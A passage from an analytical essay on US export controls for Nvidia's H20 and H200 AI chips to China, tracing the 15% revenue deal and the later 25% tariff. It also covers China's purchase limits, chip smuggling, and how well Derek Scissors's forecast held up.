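Scissors's concern raises a separate question about what China would learn from a chip. An engineer can study a design with a few chips or even one, while a company needs thousands to train a large model. If Chinese engineers have already learned what they can from Nvidia's chips, or can do so in the Emirates, refusing to sell H20s protects few secrets. They could also examine the H20 itself before the April restriction. A separate reason for a ban is that it would limit how much computing power China has.

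The worry about technology transfer is therefore a better argument for other remedies than for a ban on finished chips. Scissors pointed to two, preventing theft and punishing illegal transfers. ITIF, which opposed the H20 ban, wanted to keep strict controls on the equipment for making advanced chips, especially the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It said these controls were easier to enforce than limits on the chips, as it is easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". Allen blamed export controls for Huawei's poor chips, and Semafor's example is the control that cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips from TSMC. This supports ITIF's approach, because knowing how a chip works is of limited use to a company that cannot manufacture it.

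Selling finished chips can still lead a company to share its know-how. Soon after Trump approved the H20 sales, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the chip's security. Pottinger and Tobin suspected that Beijing wanted to pressure the company into revealing its technology. A seller with billions of dollars at stake in China would find such pressure harder to resist.

Scissors favored tighter export controls long before the H20. In his 2022 interview with The Wire China, he praised Congress for recognizing that China acquires technology through American exports. He complained that the Commerce Department had not restricted a single "foundational" technology in three and a half years because it put exporters' sales ahead of the national interest. He also said that if a private Chinese firm made a breakthrough in a sensitive technology, the firm would in effect belong to the state. That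 view gives him a reason to worry about Alibaba or Tencent having H20s, regardless of what their engineers might learn from the hardware. But this worry depends on what the chips can compute, and the evidence for that comes from Pottinger, Tobin and others.

Both sides later agreed, at least in principle, that enforcement should improve. In November 2026, after Nvidia lost its chief executive, Huang, because of an alleged Chinese intelligence operation aimed at him, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of protecting loopholes that China exploits. Castro (2026) argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for ITIF, that targeted enforcement would work better than sweeping new restrictions, which would help Chinese competitors.

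### The response to Scissors

Nobody is known to have answered Scissors by name on either the 15% payment or Blackwell. In the Associated Press story, Nvidia said it follows the government's rules and hopes to compete in China, but it did not address the charge that the payment was a tax. AMD did not immediately respond.

Others raised the same concern about trading security for money, apparently without drawing on Scissors. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to license sales that improve China's AI. Representative Krishnamoorthi said the deal showed China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Gordon that what companies could export now depended on political whim rather than careful estimates of the effect on Chinese military power. She called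 this "ruinous" for export controls, a criticism that would apply even if the government had asked for no money.

Scissors had expected the payment to fail because it was unconstitutional. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War* and is also a scholar at AEI, expected political resistance. He told Gordon in August that Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would push back against the H20 decision, and that this would probably discourage any further weakening of the controls. Less than four months later, Trump approved the much stronger H200 for China.

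## December 2025 to December 2026: what became of the deal and the prediction

By the time Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, the 15% deal on the H20 had brought in very little money, if any, and the government had not turned it into a rule. On August 27, about two weeks after Trump confirmed the deal, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, also quotes a filing in which Nvidia, despite having agreed to the payment, warned that such a request could expose it to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay.

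### China's response to the H20

Beijing was the more immediate obstacle. In August Chinese officials were already pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. They said the chips might be a security risk because American officials had discussed building in back doors and kill switches to fight smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips contained either. China then barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, which took the ban as a sign of new confidence in the country's own chip industry. The ban would also make sense without that confidence if the government was willing to accept worse chips for a while to give domestic suppliers customers.

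Kress had said that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the quarter from August to October if the political problems eased, but they came to about 1% of that. Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), a summary of the company's next quarterly filing, puts total H20 revenue under the new licenses at roughly $50 million. The total had risen to about $60 million by the annual report of February 2026, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. At the price Chinese buyers had agreed to in the spring of 2025, $60 million would buy about 4,900 chips, compared with the 1.3 million they had ordered.

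The government's 15% share of the $60 million in H20 revenue would be $9 million. Nvidia reported that revenue in its account of the H20 licenses but did not mention a payment, and there seems to be no public record of one. AMD had accepted the same terms for its MI308, so Nvidia's figures do not show how much the government collected from the whole deal.

### The H200 and the 25% charge

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the Commerce Department would let Nvidia and other American companies sell more powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20. Trump said he had discussed the arrangement with Xi Jinping. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called it a "pay-to-play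 scheme".

Xi's government was hesitant to buy the chips. Four days before the announcement, Semafor's *China cools on Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Huang was unsure whether Beijing would accept Nvidia's advanced chips even if Washington allowed their sale. FDD noted reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidy programs.

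This time BIS did publish a rule, which *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* dates to January 13, 2026. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, BIS now considers applications to ship H200s and a comparable AMD chip to China case by case, whereas applicants would previously have expected a refusal. CSIS also reports that analysts worried Nvidia could make fewer chips of equal or better quality for American customers if it used scarce manufacturing capacity to make H200s for China.

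Nvidia received its first H200 license in February 2026, covering small amounts for specific customers. When it filed its annual report that month, it had sold none and did not know whether China would let any in. Six months later, Nvidia reported that it had more licenses than it could use because the Chinese government was restricting sales. It had shipped only a fraction of the permitted chips and had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and supply orders it no longer needed. This gives some support to the worry about capacity, since Nvidia had committed supplies to expected Chinese orders, most of which never came, while it was short of supplies for its newer products.

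The H200 shipments that went through made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million, in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026. Nvidia forecast about $108 billion in total revenue for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from selling data center processors in China. Lawfare describes China as having "simultaneously approved and throttled" imports of the chips.

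| | H20 deal | H200 program |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's announcement | August 11, 2025 | December 8, 2025 |
| Government's share | 15% | 25% |
| Legal form | No published regulation | Tariff on import into the United States |
| Nvidia's first license | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Nvidia's reported sales | About $60 million in total | Under $890 million in the quarter to July 26, 2026 |

### A tariff on chips that are passing through

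Trump presented the 25% as a share of revenue, and *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* calls it an export tax, but Nvidia's filings describe it as an import tariff. The H200 licenses require the chips to be inspected in the United States before they go to the customer. Chips that would otherwise have gone directly from Asia to China therefore incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the cost on to its Chinese customers and does not expect to.

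The Export Clause does not restrict taxes on imports, which the Constitution allows Congress to levy. Congress has given the president part of that power by statute. With a tariff, the government can therefore answer Scissors's objection much better than it could in August, when it could only point to the companies' consent or argue about where the chips were made.

Unlike an H20 shipped straight from Taiwan, an H200 leaves an American state after its inspection. If a court decided that the tariff was really a tax on that departure, the government could no longer argue that the chips were never exported from a state.

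How a court would rule probably depends on when it thinks the export begins. The government could argue that the export of an H200 has not begun when the chip arrives for inspection, since it might fail and stay in the country. A challenger could reply that the export began at the factory, because the license already names a Chinese customer and the chip enters the United States only to leave again. The court might also consider whether the same tariff applies to H200s imported for American data centers. If it does, it would look like an ordinary import duty. If those chips are exempt, the tariff in effect falls only on exports, and the court might treat it as an export tax even if the government calls it an import duty.

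So the tariff makes the charge easier to defend in court, though a court could still strike it down. Nvidia has the clearest claim to an injury because it bears the whole cost of the tariff, but it has the same reason as before not to sue.

### What Scissors said next

Scissors returned to the subject no later than eight days after the H200 announcement, in the Washington Post article he wrote with Zack Cooper, an AEI colleague who works on Asian security. They contrasted Trump's follow-through on threats against Iran with what they called remarkable generosity toward China, a more important adversary. Trump had started aggressively, announcing tariff increases on Chinese goods from 25% to 145%. Then China restricted exports of rare earth magnets. Scissors and Cooper thought Washington should have expected this, because Beijing had long boasted about its rare earth reserves and had used export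 limits in earlier disputes.

The article presented the H200 approval as the latest in a series of concessions. AEI's weekly digest, *Great Powers Collide* (2025), described it as an explanation of how the administration had "caved to Chinese pressure".

This account of the problem differs from the one Scissors gave in August, when he warned that the government might give up security for tax revenue. In December he and Cooper emphasized what China could do to American industry. If they are right, the 25% charge may have been incidental, and Trump might have approved the H200 without it. Lutnick's statement that the H20 had been part of the agreement on magnets fits this account better than the August one. Both can be true, since an administration that wanted to end a dispute over magnets could still have liked being paid for it. Either way the United States would be giving up some security,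 but if Chinese pressure was the main cause, a ban on payments would do little to prevent it.

Scissors's next known statements on the matter come from November 2026, when Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were due to take over on January 3. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, Scissors (2026) argued on November 9 that passing serious China legislation before then would be hard, but that without it, Republicans would have failed almost completely on China after two years in control of the government. Other possible priorities for the remaining weeks included money to replace munitions used in the Iran war and an overhaul of federal permitting, according to Meyer and Dillard (2026) in *After losing Congress, will Republicans finally manage to pass their agenda?*

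A week later Scissors published his post against the addiction argument. He had more evidence for his view than in August 2025. The sales figures suggest that, contrary to Ray Wang's expectation, official guidance outweighed private firms' desire for Nvidia chips, at least for chips sold openly.

### Chips that reached Chinese companies anyway

Chinese companies were still using Nvidia's products. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia's direct customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion worth, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. H200s shipped to China can account for only a small part of that total. It includes any products that Chinese companies bought directly for use outside China. It also includes consumer products and goods that manufacturers and distributors pass on to buyers elsewhere, so it does not show how much computing power Chinese AI companies gained.

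Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in another country's data centers. Because the chips never enter China, their owner doesn't need a license to export them there, and Beijing's import limits don't apply. The other way to get the chips is smuggling. In March 2026 senators asked Lutnick to pause or reconsider all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Their letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cited large-scale diversion through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. That week the Justice Department had indicted three people linked to the server maker Supermicro.

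The issue became much more prominent in November 2026, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the alleged Chinese intelligence operation. On November 13 China warned the United States against responding with new chip controls, according to Political Wire's *China Warns Against New U.S. Export Controls On Chips* (2026). Three days later the Trump administration announced new controls. The rule restricts overseas data centers and is meant to counter smuggling, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026). In *Nvidia*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the curb on remote use as overdue but asked whether Beijing would retaliate.

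Treasury Secretary Bessent, who in 2025 had called the 15% deal a possible model for other industries, now asked Nvidia who had been responsible for following the export rules. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted Lutnick to testify about how his department had enforced them. In the state-run newspaper Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts said Washington was using the scandal as a pretext for controls it already wanted. They have a point about the timing, since the senators' letter came more than seven months before the scandal, but the letter also shows that the senators were already worried about smuggling.

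Huang soon returned, and on December 3 he testified to the Senate Banking Committee as Nvidia's chief executive. Senators asked him how many chips had been diverted to China and how, according to CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The chip research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated, in an earlier article on Huang's resignation, that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China used more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the estimate the day after the hearing. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales are less than 1% of even the lower number.

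That comparison complicates the case against Nvidia's "addiction" strategy. China's refusal to buy H20s suggests that its government does not want to depend on Nvidia, but the smuggling suggests that many Chinese users still depend on its chips and are willing to break American law to get them. The smuggling may also help explain why Beijing could turn down the H20, which was weaker than many of the chips buyers could get illegally or rent abroad.

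Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026) that both the White House and Congress now look more likely to tighten limits than to relax them again. But the November rule targeted smuggling and data centers abroad, and the licensed sale of H200s with a 25% tariff is a separate program.

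### The forecast and the record

Scissors was right that the 15% payment would not last. It never became a regulation, H20 sales almost stopped within about six months, and the next deal used a different rate and legal form.

There is little sign that constitutional objections to the payment kept sales small. No court is known to have ruled on it, and BIS granted licenses and Nvidia sold some chips under them despite doubts about its legality. China's refusal to buy is enough to explain the low sales. Chinese officials would have had the same reasons to discourage purchases if the payment had been legal, and the U.S. government's 15% share would still have been tiny.

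The law may have had a less visible influence on how the government collected its share. Officials had months to write the 15% into a regulation and did not. When they wanted 25% on the H200, they collected it as a tariff, a kind of tax that the Export Clause does not mention. Government lawyers may well have advised them to do so. Otherwise it would be strange to require the chips to pass through the United States, although the inspection there could have its own security purpose. If legal advice was the reason, Scissors had correctly identified a weakness in the deal, but the government responded by imposing the charge in a new form at a higher rate.

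This makes the forecast look worse if "durable" refers to charging for permission to sell chips to China, and not just to the 15% share. Nvidia was still reporting such a charge in August 2026, a year after Scissors spoke. So far the government has imposed the charge only in the kind of exceptional case he described, in which it allows the sale of a controlled product that it had previously refused to let China buy.

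In that case, Scissors had warned, the country would be risking its security for revenue. The government later approved a much stronger chip and asked for a larger share, as one would expect if he was right. But this is weak evidence that money drove the decision, since he and Cooper soon offered Chinese pressure as an explanation. The sums have also been small. The $9 million that Nvidia would have owed on its H20s would cover less than six minutes of Pentagon spending. A 25% tariff on the H200s it shipped in the quarter to July 2026 would come to less than $223 million, if it applied to the full sale price.

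The licensed sales have probably also done little harm to U.S. security, because Nvidia shipped so few chips. But the United States had approved more chips than China would accept. If Beijing lifted its restrictions, Nvidia could ship the rest of the H200s it already has licenses for, and both the revenue and the security risk would grow.
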